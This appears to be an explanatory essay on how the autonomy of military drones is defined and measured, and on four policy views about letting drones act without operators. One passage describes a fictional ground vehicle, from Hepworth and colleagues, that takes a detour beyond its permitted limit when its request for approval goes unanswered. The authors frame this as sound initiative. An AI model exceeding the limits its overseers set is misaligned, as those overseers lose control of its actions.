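# The growing autonomy of military drones: less operator input, harder environments and more freedom to change plans

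## How a drone's autonomy is described and measured

A military drone is a vehicle without a crew that an armed force uses for surveillance or attack. Most are aircraft, but some are ground vehicles or boats. The person who flies, tasks or supervises the drone is its operator. The operator commanded every movement of the earliest drones, such as the radio-controlled planes that American fighter pilots used for target practice in the Second World War. Engineers have since shifted much of that work to software, and a drone's ability to act with less operator input is usually called autonomy.

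People who work on drones do not agree on what "autonomy" means. Heather Penney, a researcher at the Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies, considers this a practical danger. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Unclear Definitions Risk to Success in Fielding Autonomous Aircraft* reports that the institute urged the US Air Force to adopt common definitions so that the people who set requirements and the engineers who meet them do not misunderstand each other.

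Two lawyers, Marra and McNeil, provide one of the clearer vocabularies for describing a drone's autonomy in *Understanding "The Loop"* (2013). They predicted that future drones would need less human interaction, tolerate more uncertainty in their surroundings and pursue their missions more assertively. To make the prediction precise, they borrowed from engineering a model of what a machine does from moment to moment and three measures of how independently it does those things.

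### The decision cycle

The OODA loop was originally a model of human decision-making. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who had flown F-86 fighters in the Korean War, wanted to explain why American pilots beat Soviet-built MiG-15s. He argued that the advantage lay with the pilot who made faster and more accurate decisions and so disrupted the opponent's. Boyd divided the process into four stages: observe, orient, decide and act. Their initials give the loop its name, and it is what "the loop" refers to in debates about drones.

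Marra and McNeil explain the stages using the example of a robot, Hal, that must travel a mile down a road. Halfway along, a boulder blocks the way.

Hal must first observe. It needs sensors with a field of view wide enough to cover the boulder and the ground on either side, and software that can distinguish different kinds of objects. Errors here carry through the rest of the cycle. For example, if Hal misses the open ground to the left, it cannot later choose it as a route.

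To orient is to draw conclusions from those readings, in this case that the boulder is too heavy to push and too tall to climb, and that there is a gap on the left. A person does this without slowing down, but Hal may have to slow down or stop while its processors work, and it may hit the boulder if they are too slow.

Marra and McNeil think the decide stage is perhaps the hardest for a machine. A crude version of Hal stops at any obstacle and calls its operator. A better one follows a routine: it turns left ninety degrees, goes forward five feet, turns right, checks whether the way is clear, and repeats these steps if it is not. A more capable version compares several possible moves for safety, speed and efficiency. Hal must then act within the limits of its body, so it cannot jump the boulder if it is a wheeled rover or lift it if it has no arms.

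The main reason for using Boyd's model is that a machine can be good at one stage and poor at another. Engineers had independently reached a similar division. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) offered designers a basis for choosing which functions to automate and how far. Their four types of function (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing the action) correspond almost one for one to Boyd's stages. They also conceded that any four-stage model grossly oversimplifies, since the stages overlap in time and feed back into each other.

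Another objection is that people oversimplify Boyd's ideas. In its 2009 plan for unmanned aircraft, which Marra and McNeil cite, the Air Force valued drones for their potential to compress the cycle, which implies that the faster side wins. Raska (2025), in *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making*, points out that Boyd spent two decades moving away from such a simple view. In his later briefings, the core of the process was orientation, which was shaped by culture, experience and learning. The real advantage lay in disrupting how the enemy made sense of events. Raska worries that software trained on past data will speed up orientation but do it worse. This is a fair objection to rating a drone by its cycle time. It applies less to using the four stages as a checklist of what a machine has to be able to do, which is how Marra and McNeil mostly use them.

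### Automation, autonomy and the three measures

An automated machine carries out set steps without a person, while an autonomous one can choose how to reach a goal. Hal's left-turn routine is automation, even though nobody touches the controls, because a programmer wrote the steps in advance. If Hal receives only a destination and finds its own way around obstacles, it has some autonomy.

The word "choose" can mislead here, because in philosophy and law autonomy belongs to free agents who can answer for what they do. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argue that machines never make decisions in that sense and only execute processes. They treat machine autonomy as a sliding scale, as do Marra and McNeil, who put a welding robot in a car factory near one end and a drone that could seek, identify and kill an enemy without human help near the other. Since no sharp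 line separates the two ends, a description of a drone's autonomy has to specify how much it has and over what.

Marra and McNeil adopted three measures of autonomy from Troy Jones and Mitch Leammukda, engineers at the Charles Stark Draper Laboratory in Massachusetts who had written about how to test autonomous systems.

*Independence* is how rarely an operator must interact with the machine for it to complete its mission. At one extreme, the operator presses "go" and does nothing more. At the other, Hal works like a remote-controlled toy car and stops as soon as the commands stop. In between, Hal might drive alone on clear road but request permission to go around obstacles, or the operator might be able to veto Hal's actions without having to approve each one.

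*Adaptability* is how well the machine works in surroundings that its makers did not foresee. Without sensors, Hal cannot detect a boulder, but with good sensors and flexible software it can get past one whose size and mass no programmer anticipated. Military usage relies heavily on this measure. *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (2024) identifies a "defense view of autonomy", distinguished by the system's ability to react to uncertainty without outside control. Adaptability also limits how independently a machine can work. If Hal cannot detect boulders, for example, someone will have to steer it in a quarry.

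*Assertiveness* is how far a machine is able and allowed to change its plan, without asking, to complete its mission. Marra and McNeil also call this "discretion". An unassertive machine is told to stop at any obstacle and wait. A highly assertive one has a destination and the ability and authority to remove whatever is in the way, and it may accept a riskier manoeuvre when it is stuck. People normally set the goals and the machine changes only how it pursues them, although Marra and McNeil allow that a system close to full autonomy might change the goals too.

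Adaptability and assertiveness are different but easy to confuse. Hal might classify a strange rock correctly, compute three good ways around it, and still not move because its instructions are to wait. A machine with wide permission to change its plan but a poor estimate of its position is more worrying.

Each measure can take a different value at each stage of the decision cycle, so a full description of a drone's autonomy would include twelve values, one for each of the three measures at each of the four stages.

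| | Observe | Orient | Decide | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Independence** | Does a person point the sensors? | Does a person interpret the images? | Does a person pick or approve the next move? | Does a person steer or fire? |
| **Adaptability** | Do the sensors still work in dust, smoke or darkness? | Can the software make sense of objects and places that are new to it? | Does it have workable options when the situation is one nobody planned for? | Can the vehicle handle the actual wind or terrain? |
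| **Assertiveness** | May the drone turn its sensors to something outside its instructions? | May it discard the planners' picture of the area for its own? | May it change the route, the method or the objective? | May it carry out the change before anyone replies? |

The American Global Hawk reconnaissance drone, as Marra and McNeil describe it, shows why a single word cannot describe a drone's autonomy. It had considerable independence at the act stage, since it could take off and land unassisted once an operator pressed a button. But it had almost no assertiveness at the observe stage, because it could not direct its camera towards areas that its own software had picked out as interesting.

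Jones and Leammukda regarded a drone's degree of autonomy as something the customer and the development team control. Designers can give the drone control over its flight path and leave the firing of a missile entirely to a person. They can also let the operator switch between settings during a mission, as the Predator and Reaper drones did with their manual, semi-autonomous and pre-programmed flight modes.

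### Why a missile that flies alone is not very autonomous

The version of the Tomahawk cruise missile that the United States fired in the Gulf War is a good test of whether all three measures of autonomy are necessary. It needed almost no operator input after launch, so if autonomy meant only the absence of human input, it would rank above nearly every later drone.

The missile's crew had to set its target before launch and could not change it in flight. The route had to cross terrain that people had already mapped and loaded into the missile's memory, and the missile could not respond to changes along the route or at its end. Its independence was very high, because people exercised all the judgement in the mission before launch, but its adaptability was very low. Its assertiveness was close to nil, since it could neither switch targets nor leave the mapped ground.

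By contrast, the remote-controlled reconnaissance drones of the Vietnam War could handle many unexpected situations because an operator watched through a television link and could respond. The drones could handle none on their own, and several crashed over North Vietnam when the data link cut out. Marra and McNeil place both kinds of machine at the bottom of the autonomy spectrum, for different reasons.

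A commentary in eVTOL News, a trade publication on electric aircraft, maintains that autonomy is binary and that a lack of human supervision is enough to make a system autonomous, whatever the system does. On this view, the developer creates automation, and the user grants it autonomy by letting it run unsupervised. The view is partly right, because permission is separate from ability, and a capable drone under tight restrictions behaves like a simple one. But it puts the Tomahawk and a drone that searches for its own targets in the same class. The standard legal definition of an autonomous weapon is similarly broad. It depends on whether a person must intervene after activation, and Lundgren and Wood note that it includes landmines.

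### Scales of autonomy

Engineers have often wanted a single number instead of twelve entries. The best-known scale has ten levels and comes from Thomas Sheridan, who studied robotics and how people supervise machines. His work on the scale goes back to the 1970s.

| Level | Division of work between person and computer |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person does everything, with no help. |
| 2 | The computer lists all the options. |
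| 3 | The computer cuts the list to a few. |
| 4 | The computer recommends one option. |
| 5 | The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves. |
| 6 | The person has a limited time to veto; then the computer acts. |
| 7 | The computer acts, then always informs the person. |
| 8 | The computer acts and informs the person only on request. |
| 9 | The computer acts and informs the person only if its program so determines. |
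| 10 | The computer decides and acts on everything and disregards the person. |

The important step is from level 5, the last level at which a person must agree before the system acts, to level 6, where the system acts unless a person objects. Marra and McNeil describe levels 6 to 9 as leaving the operator varying degrees of approval or veto, but as the scale is worded, only level 6 allows a veto before the act. From level 7 upwards, the levels differ in who is told afterwards.

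This scale measures only independence, mostly at the decide stage. It does not account for how unfamiliar the surroundings may be or how far the machine may depart from its plan. A Tomahawk in flight would rank near the top if it were scored only on its independence from its operator.

The US Air Force Research Laboratory built a scale with aircraft in mind. Its team reasoned in 2002, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Autonomy Question*, that they were designing algorithms to replace a pilot's decision functions, and so the pilot's functions were the thing to measure against. The result has eleven levels, from 0 to 10:

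- 0: remotely piloted vehicle
- 1: carries out a pre-planned mission
- 2: changeable mission
- 3: robust response to faults and events in real time
- 4: vehicle that adapts to faults and events
- 5: real-time coordination among several vehicles
- 6: real-time cooperation among several vehicles
- 7: knowledge of the battlespace (the whole area of the fighting)
- 8: battlespace cognizance for a single vehicle
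- 9: battlespace cognizance for a swarm
- 10: fully autonomous

Unlike Sheridan's, this scale has a separate entry for each stage of the decision cycle. Three of its rows give the idea.

| Level | Observe | Orient | Decide | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Flight-control sensors and an onboard camera | Data go by radio to a remote pilot, who sends back commands | Nothing on board; the pilot decides | The remote pilot controls the aircraft |
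| 5 | Onboard sensors detect outside targets; software combines their data with data from elsewhere | The group of drones diagnoses faults and manages its resources | The drone plans its path for present and predicted conditions and avoids collisions | The group carries out a tactical plan that someone outside it has assigned |
| 10 | Awareness of everything in the battlespace | Coordination with others as needed | Capable of total independence | Needs little guidance of any kind |

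A drone can therefore be at level 10 for observing and level 5 for deciding. Marra and McNeil, who give this example, say such a drone would detect every object around it and avoid collisions, but would need human help with any larger objective. They place all the early systems they survey, including the Tomahawk, at level 0 or 1, which is more sensible than the result Sheridan's scale would give.

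The Air Force laboratory developed its scale partly for situations in which one operator controls several vehicles, so the middle levels are based on coordination with other drones, and a highly capable drone that flies alone has no obvious place among them. The top level, awareness of everything in the battlespace, is an aspiration, and it is hard to see what trial could confirm that a drone had reached it.

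The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took a third approach. Between 2003 and 2007 it held 17 workshops with government laboratories, the armed services and contractors. The outcome, which Huang, Messina and Albus (2007), in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, set out, rates a system on three axes:

- *human independence*, for instance the share of the mission that the onboard processors plan and execute;
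- *mission complexity*, which rises with time limits, required precision, collaboration, rules of engagement and the presence of adversaries;
- *environmental complexity*, which rises with rough terrain, poor light and radio interference, and falls where satellite positioning or markers help the vehicle find its way.

Each axis has its own set of metrics, and the score on an axis is a weighted average of them. A further average could reduce the three scores to one, but Huang and colleagues thought the resulting index would probably be too simple to convey what a system can do. During the work the group even renamed its central concept, from "levels of autonomy" to "contextual autonomous capability". Their reason for having three axes is much like the lesson of the Tomahawk. A washing machine needs no human interaction during a wash cycle, and nobody would credit it with a high level of autonomy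 on that account. (The Tomahawk itself falls outside the framework, whose definition of an unmanned system excludes missiles.)

Two of the axes match Marra and McNeil's measures fairly well: human independence corresponds to independence, and environmental complexity to adaptability. Mission complexity and assertiveness do not correspond, because mission complexity is about how hard the assigned job is, while assertiveness is about how much freedom the machine has in doing it. A drone might complete a long and intricate mission by following its plan exactly, or have wide freedom on a simple one. NIST's definition takes the goals "as assigned" and includes freedom to replan only indirectly, as one of the things that make a system more independent of people. That is a real gap for anyone concerned about drones departing from their instructions. However, the NIST framework captures the difficulty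 of the task, which Marra and McNeil's three measures leave out. Its scores can also help assess a mission's risk, which Huang and colleagues suggest grows with the gap between the capability the mission demands and the capability the system has.

Huang and colleagues say the workshops left open how to measure a machine's own abilities, and they accept that the three axes overlap.

### Objections to levels

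A task force of the Defense Science Board, a committee that gives independent advice to the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed many of the studies of "levels of autonomy" that the Pentagon had funded. Its report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), recommended that the Pentagon abandon such scales.

The task force argued in part that a drone performs several functions at once, and its designers may have delegated some of them to software and kept others for a person. The drone can therefore be at several levels of autonomy simultaneously, and the mix changes between take-off, transit and the approach to a target. Labelling the whole vehicle "level 6" implies that it stays at one level for the entire flight. The task force attributed such labels to a misreading of Sheridan. He had meant his levels to describe how a person and a machine were interacting at a given time, but later readers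 had treated them as a series of goals for engineers to reach.

The ladder also affects design, because engineers whose goal is to reach the next level concentrate on the computer and neglect the people who work with it. The task force found that this produced brittle systems that worked well only in the conditions their designers expected, and that the armed forces needed extra staff to fill the gaps. It observed that no system is fully autonomous, just as no soldier is, and wanted the department to treat autonomy as a capability of people and machine together.

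In place of levels, it proposed that designers examine a system from three viewpoints. The first is who uses the autonomy, from the operator of a vehicle or sensor through the team leader to the mission commander. The second is how the division of work changes over the phases of a mission. The third is the five trade-offs that any design involves, which designers should make explicit. One is between optimality and resilience. Software tuned for well-understood situations gives more precise results there but tends to be more brittle elsewhere. Another is between efficiency and thoroughness in planning, where the danger is that the system locks itself into the wrong plan.

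The criticism of discrete steps does not apply to the three measures, because each is a matter of degree and can vary by stage. The criticism of looking only at the machine still partly applies. A drone that rarely needs its operator scores well on independence even if a large staff on the ground must plan its flights and sort its imagery. However, the Defense Science Board was writing for people who design and buy systems, and a lawmaker deciding what to permit has more reason to ask what the machine can do alone.

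Because people define autonomy for different purposes, Lundgren and Wood argue in a November 2026 draft paper that no single definition will serve everyone. They propose a template that describes a machine as having autonomy of *level n* in *functions x, y and z*. The functions can be Boyd's four stages or the more detailed list that air forces use for an attack (find, fix, track, target, engage and assess). The function matters as much as the level. Software that tracks a target a person has already identified raises fewer concerns than software that finds a target for a person to track, although both automate one of the two steps.

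According to the Mitchell Institute's *Beyond Pixie Dust* (2022), the Pentagon's drone categories did not address autonomy and NIST's levels did not specifically address aircraft. The institute's own framework separates the core functions that keep an aircraft flying and navigating from those that carry out its mission.

A user who names the function still needs to measure the drone's autonomy in it. Lundgren and Wood leave *n* for the user to define, which requires a scale or set of measures. "High independence and low adaptability in navigation" is more informative than "level 7 in navigation" and harder to misread.

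### In, on and out of the loop

Public debate mostly uses just three terms. A person is *in the loop* when the machine cannot complete its decision cycle without that person's input or approval. A person is *on the loop* when they monitor a machine that proceeds by itself and can step in. A person is *out of the loop* when the machine completes the cycle with no person taking part. On Sheridan's scale, level 5 is in the loop, level 6 is on the loop and level 10 is out of the loop.

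The three phrases have the same weakness as levels when they describe a whole drone. In an earlier, shorter version of *Understanding "The Loop"*, Marra and McNeil (2012) point out that a machine runs through its cycle hundreds or thousands of times in one mission, and that the cycles have different purposes. A drone above a busy highway, for example, might follow a speeding car in one cycle and disable it in another. A law could let the drone complete a cycle on its own if the cycle only moves it through empty airspace, but require a person's agreement for any cycle that affects people. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether that person must approve the action in advance or may veto it. Marra and McNeil expect this choice to affect outcomes, as research on default rules suggests.

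The Air Force's plans for uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside crewed ones already mix the terms in this way. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes the human flight leads in these operations as "on the loop", whereas the pilots of today's remotely piloted aircraft are "in the loop". The uncrewed aircraft would fly and manoeuvre with varying independence, but a human flight lead or mission commander would stay in the loop for weapons use, since one of them would have to consent before any aircraft used a weapon.

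## Four views of how far drone autonomy will and should go

Marra and McNeil predicted what drones would become able to do. There are four main views on how far armed forces should let drones do it. Ukrainian commanders and some American planners want drones that can finish a mission when their operators cannot contact them. Manufacturers and the Pentagon's current policy favour giving software most functions while people remain responsible for decisions about using force. The Red Cross, the UN Secretary-General and a coalition of campaign groups want a treaty to ban some weapons that select their own targets and restrict the rest. Researchers at GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, think the technology is not ready, and advise the US military to keep training pilots while preparing for rapid progress.

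These positions overlap. Ukraine's forces, for example, want as much autonomy as they can get, but they still have a person decide whether to attack.

### Drones that finish the mission alone

The argument begins with the radio link that carries a remotely piloted drone's video to its operator and the operator's commands back. An enemy who jams either signal can defeat the drone without hitting it. A better pilot would not help, because the commands never reach the aircraft, so only onboard software can fly the rest of the mission.

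Ukraine has the most pressing reasons to want such software. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. According to the paper, the Ukrainian military's central objective is to replace soldiers in direct combat with autonomous systems. Russia has many more soldiers, and Ukraine lacks the people, training resources and time to match it. Soldiers also get tired, suffer from stress and bad weather, and cannot process data from many sensors at once. No written strategy sets out this objective, but commanders broadly share it, and it already guides what they buy.

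Autonomy can also ease a shortage of pilots before it replaces any of them. CSIS found that soldiers could learn to use drones with autonomous features in half an hour to a day, whereas flying by hand had required extensive practice. CSIS also credits autonomous navigation with a much higher rate of successful strikes.

In the long run Ukraine's forces want autonomy at every step from gathering intelligence to tracking a target, with human input limited to the decision to engage. CSIS calls the present arrangement "human-in-the-loop", but it describes a human power to override, which is on-the-loop. If jamming cuts the link, a drone that needs approval cannot attack, while one that is only subject to a veto can still attack and nobody can stop it.

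The US Air Force expected this shift in its 2009 plan for unmanned aircraft, which looked ahead to 2047. Its planners thought people would increasingly move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", mainly because computers would eventually complete Boyd's cycle far faster than any person. They also wanted one pilot to control several aircraft, so that fewer people would be needed. But they said machines could be allowed to make lethal decisions only after political and military leaders had resolved the legal and ethical questions, which those leaders have still not done seventeen years later.

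Another reason for more autonomy is that if every drone needs its own pilot, the supply of pilots limits how many drones a force can use at once, however cheap the drones become. On 30 September 2026 the US Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of robotic systems across the armed forces. He said the lesson of Ukraine was the need for a system built to adapt, in which soldiers, engineers and entrepreneurs revise equipment quickly and close to the front (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the date for the command's initial operational capability. The command's mission includes "winning the cost exchange" (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*), which means destroying things that cost the enemy more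 than the drones cost to build.

In Vincent's accounts, Hegseth and his planners talk about scale, cost and adaptation but do not settle who decides to fire. They are also creating career paths for robotics specialists in each service, so they evidently expect to need many people.

Competition between countries strengthens the case. President Trump asserts in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) that America's competitors use autonomous technologies with "little regard for appropriate human oversight". The memorandum offers no evidence, but if the claim is true, a force that waits for human approval may have to fight one that does not.

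People who want to keep decisions on force in human hands have a good reply to the argument from jamming. A drone that has lost its link needs to navigate and stay on course, but it does not necessarily need to choose what to attack. If a person selects the target before the link fails, terminal guidance software can steer the drone over the last stretch. This gives the drone independence at the act stage but very little at the decide stage. The reply is weaker when nobody can choose the target in advance, as when a drone must search for a mobile missile launcher beyond radio range. The military must then either give up the attack or let the drone pick the target.

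### Delegated functions, with people deciding on force

BAE Systems, a British arms manufacturer, argues for delegation in *Why military autonomy should think like a brain, not a black box* (2026). In the article's example, a team of drones finds a target, works out the safest route and picks the best aircraft for the strike, then stops because a person must decide whether to strike. Robert Merryweather, the company's technology director, compares this with a human drone operator, whom the armed forces trust to fly the aircraft but not to make decisions about the mission. A drone could have wide freedom, but only within its permissions.

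BAE describes a layered design. Simple reflexes avoid collisions and carry out urgent commands. Tactical software might move one drone to get better reception of an unfamiliar radio signal and send another to look at the source. Slower software keeps revising the plan for the whole mission. A final layer, which BAE calls governance, checks every proposed action against fixed constraints such as the rules of engagement, the need for human authorisation and the boundaries of the permitted area. This layer is deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same result.

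This design is attractive because engineers could check the governance layer thoroughly even if they could not predict everything the software above it would propose. However, some constraints are much easier to check than others. A drone can test "stay inside this area" against its own position. Testing "attack only military vehicles" depends on its target recognition software, and if that software mistakes a tractor for a tank, the attack will pass the check. BAE's article is promotional and gives no test results.

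The Pentagon's policy, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, dates from 2012 and was last revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, this does not mean that a person must approve every attack, though people often read it that way. The paper calls a US colonel "simply wrong" for saying so in 2021.

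The US government explained in 2018 that "appropriate" is a flexible term, and that the right level of judgement can differ between weapons and even between functions of the same weapon. Judgement means that people decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and take care that the use is lawful. It does not require them to control the weapon manually.

The directive also requires developers to test a weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended or, if it cannot, break off or request further input. Senior officials must approve any autonomous weapon the policy covers before formal development and again before the forces field it, but the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review for urgent military need.

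The policy may soon change. Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* puts the deadline in early September, but the Pentagon appears not to have published a new version by early December. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee has endorsed a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. Only Congress could then change that requirement, whereas the Pentagon can rewrite a directive by itself.

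Proposals also differ on what the update should cover. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the existing definitions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that they should cover the software that combines sensor data and selects targets, as well as the drone that delivers the strike. This seems sensible, because a drone that only flies to given coordinates may have little autonomy even though a program elsewhere chose them. The directive also excludes unarmed drones, including those that find targets for other weapons.

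Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) make a more ambitious proposal in *Meaningful Human Command*. Many participants in the debate want "meaningful human control", which Hepworth and colleagues define as direct oversight by an operator who can intervene. They think this demand defeats the purpose of autonomy, because it relies on a communications link that an enemy can break and gives up the speed that made the machine useful. They would instead adapt *mission command*, in which an officer tells subordinates what to achieve, why, and within what limits, and lets them work out how. They accept that one principle of mission command, mutual trust, does not apply to machines, and that others, such as initiative and shared understanding, apply only in some circumstances.

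They illustrate the idea with a fictional ground vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses a route and tells the vehicle to ask before making any change that adds more than 5 per cent to the journey time. It slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2 to 3 per cent, and informs the commander. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle asks for permission, but the message does not get through. It takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves partway through.

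When nobody answers, the ground vehicle goes past the limit of its permission, which Hepworth and colleagues regard as what a good human subordinate would do. BAE's drones stop at the limit of theirs. Most people would probably want the vehicle to keep going with a casualty on board, but they might feel differently about an armed drone that relaxed its limits because nobody answered.

Supporters of a treaty object that such policies leave too much to the people who apply them. Human Rights Watch (2023) acknowledged that the revised directive added design constraints and review requirements, but criticised it for keeping the waivers and leaving key terms ambiguous. Congress has since required the Pentagon to notify it of any waiver, which addresses part of the complaint. The terms remain ambiguous, and a government could describe almost any amount of human involvement as "appropriate".

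### Legal limits on weapons that select their own targets

The International Committee of the Red Cross argued in 2021 that autonomous weapons make it hard for people to reach the judgements that the laws of war require. People must distinguish civilians from combatants and judge whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. But an autonomous weapon strikes when its sensor readings match a general description of a target, so the person who activates it does not choose, and may not know, exactly what it will hit, or when and where. The Red Cross also objects on ethical grounds to letting sensors and software replace a human decision to kill someone.

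It therefore recommends two bans: one on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and one on those designed or used to attack people. It would allow others under restrictions. These might limit attacks to objects that are military by nature, in places without civilians, within a limited time and area, and require supervision that allows a person to step in. The proposed rules concern the application of force, so they would leave much drone autonomy unrestricted, including taking off, navigating and searching.

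The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has called machines with the power to take lives without human involvement "morally repugnant". In October 2023 he and the president of the Red Cross jointly urged states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, has pressed for the same thing.

Most of the diplomacy has taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. In November 2023 its members gave a group of experts until 2026 to consider what an instrument might contain. Stop Killer Robots complained in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* that the mandate was to discuss elements of an instrument "and not to actually negotiate anything".

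The experts nevertheless made progress. Their chair, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, circulated a draft in December 2025. The Indian news site ThePrint reported that it called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", which combines the Pentagon's preferred word, "judgment", with the campaigners' word, "control". According to WILPF, a women's peace organisation, the number of states in favour of negotiating from the draft rose from over 40 to over 70 during the March 2026 session. A United Nations transcript shows that the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September.

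Stop Killer Robots (2026) wanted states to agree at the convention's review conference in November to negotiate a protocol on autonomous weapons, but they did not. The conference ended on 21 November after an all-night session failed to overcome Russian objections, according to the Guardian's reporting as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). More than 100 states had wanted a new law, and seven of them (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had led a push to negotiate a treaty within a year. But the convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision. Its members agreed only "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that might not be legally binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker outcome to American as well as Russian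 opposition. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the talks will continue until 2028.

Presidents Trump and Xi also discussed the subject when they met in Shenzhen that month. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. In China's account of the talks, the countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke noted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and gave no details.

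These statements leave open how involved a person must be. "Involved" could mean that a person approves each strike, or that a person approves the mission and the drone does the rest. The United States could accept the second reading without changing its present policy. Both governments thought human control worth endorsing in public, but neither has committed to a rule that anyone could check.

Hepworth and colleagues argue that a chain of responsibility always exists for what an autonomous weapon does, because people design it, approve it and decide to launch it. This is a fair answer to the common argument that nobody would be responsible, but it does not address the Red Cross's concern that the responsible person may not know what the weapon will attack.

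Countries that fear an attack raise a harder objection. If Ukraine accepted a ban and Russia did not, the ban would bind only the defender. States have agreed to bans without the major military powers before, as they did with the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines. But several European states have recently withdrawn from that treaty because of the threat from Russia, which suggests that such bans may not hold when a country feels it might need the weapon.

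### Many pilots now, and preparation for rapid gains

In *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments* (November 2026), GovAI concludes that general-purpose AI does not yet match human drone operators in capability or speed, and that the models fast enough for a drone are too narrow for many battlefield decisions. The US military should therefore expect to train and maintain many drone pilots for the foreseeable future.

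GovAI thinks capable autonomous drones may not be far off. It estimates that models as capable as today's best will take at least one to three years to fit on most drones, but warns that they may still not work in combat. The advice is best understood as insurance against misjudging when autonomy will arrive. If autonomy arrives early, the military can use some of its surplus pilots to supervise drones. But the military will have drones it cannot use properly if autonomy arrives late and the pilots have gone.

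Other evidence supports GovAI's caution. CSIS found a significant gap between what Ukraine's forces wanted and what their equipment could do. Sensors failed in harsh weather, and software tracked fast or camouflaged targets poorly. CSIS concluded that the war did not yet involve autonomy as the Pentagon defines it: the ability to accomplish goals with minimal supervision in complex and unpredictable surroundings. But its account mostly covers events up to the end of 2024, so it is weak evidence about what drones could do two years later. Hepworth and colleagues are more optimistic about delegating to machines, but they too say it would be difficult to point to a fully autonomous weapon that anyone has deployed successfully.

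Second, GovAI advises the Pentagon to prepare for rapid improvement. It recommends developing evaluations that compare autonomous systems with human standards of decision-making in harsh, realistic conditions. It also recommends trying a variety of models and computing arrangements, since nobody yet knows which will be most robust, and collecting good training data for developers.

Some of GovAI's advice is for AI companies. The leading American developers keep their models' weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) private, and their safeguards make the models hard to use for military work. The best models with freely available weights are Chinese. GovAI worries that the US military will have to choose between Chinese models, which might contain vulnerabilities, and weaker American ones. It suggests that American companies consider giving vetted defence firms access to coding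 tools with fewer restrictions, and building models that run on limited hardware. It also advises them to watch for adversaries who use AI coding agents to develop drones.

GovAI is cautious about relying on autonomous drones now, but several of its recommendations would help them arrive sooner. It acknowledges valid safety concerns about this, and asks companies to weigh them against the risk that the United States will depend on worse or less trustworthy models. Someone could accept the advice about pilots and reject the advice about helping to build military models, because they rest on different arguments.

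GovAI also expects armed forces to field less robust systems before the technology matures, especially for tasks that do not involve lethal force and in places without civilians or friendly troops. The Red Cross would permit some autonomous weapons under similar conditions, but it wants a law to stop militaries from going further, whereas GovAI is predicting what they will find useful.

Ukrainian commanders could reply that software should be compared with having no pilot rather than a skilled one, because a drone that has lost its link has no pilot, and even mediocre software may do better than that. They could add that an army already short of soldiers cannot keep a large reserve of pilots as insurance. The argument is strong for drones that attack military vehicles at the front, where the alternative is often a wasted drone. It is weaker where a mistake could kill civilians, because losing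 the drone would be better than that.

Supporters of a treaty worry instead about timing. Counted from November 2026, GovAI's estimate implies that models as capable as today's best could fit on most drones as early as late 2027. The UN talks are due to run until 2028 and may produce nothing binding even then. If governments prepare for the technology and leave the rules until later, they may have to negotiate over weapons their armed forces already use.

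### Questions that divide the four views

Part of the disagreement is moral. Greater accuracy will not persuade someone who believes a machine should never decide to kill a person. But most of the other arguments depend on facts about drones, and better evidence on the following questions should change at least some people's positions.

- What have drones already done without an operator? A ban is easier to agree before armed forces depend on a weapon, and the claim that the technology is not ready becomes harder to defend if it already works in combat.
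- Can drones navigate in unfamiliar surroundings when an enemy is jamming them? A drone that is meant to finish its mission alone must be able to do this. So must one that is meant to stay inside a permitted area, since it has to know where it is.
- Can they recognise the right target? If not, fixed rules about what a drone may attack will give little protection.
- How much decision-making fits on board? GovAI's advice to keep many pilots depends heavily on the answer, as does any plan for drones that must work without a link.
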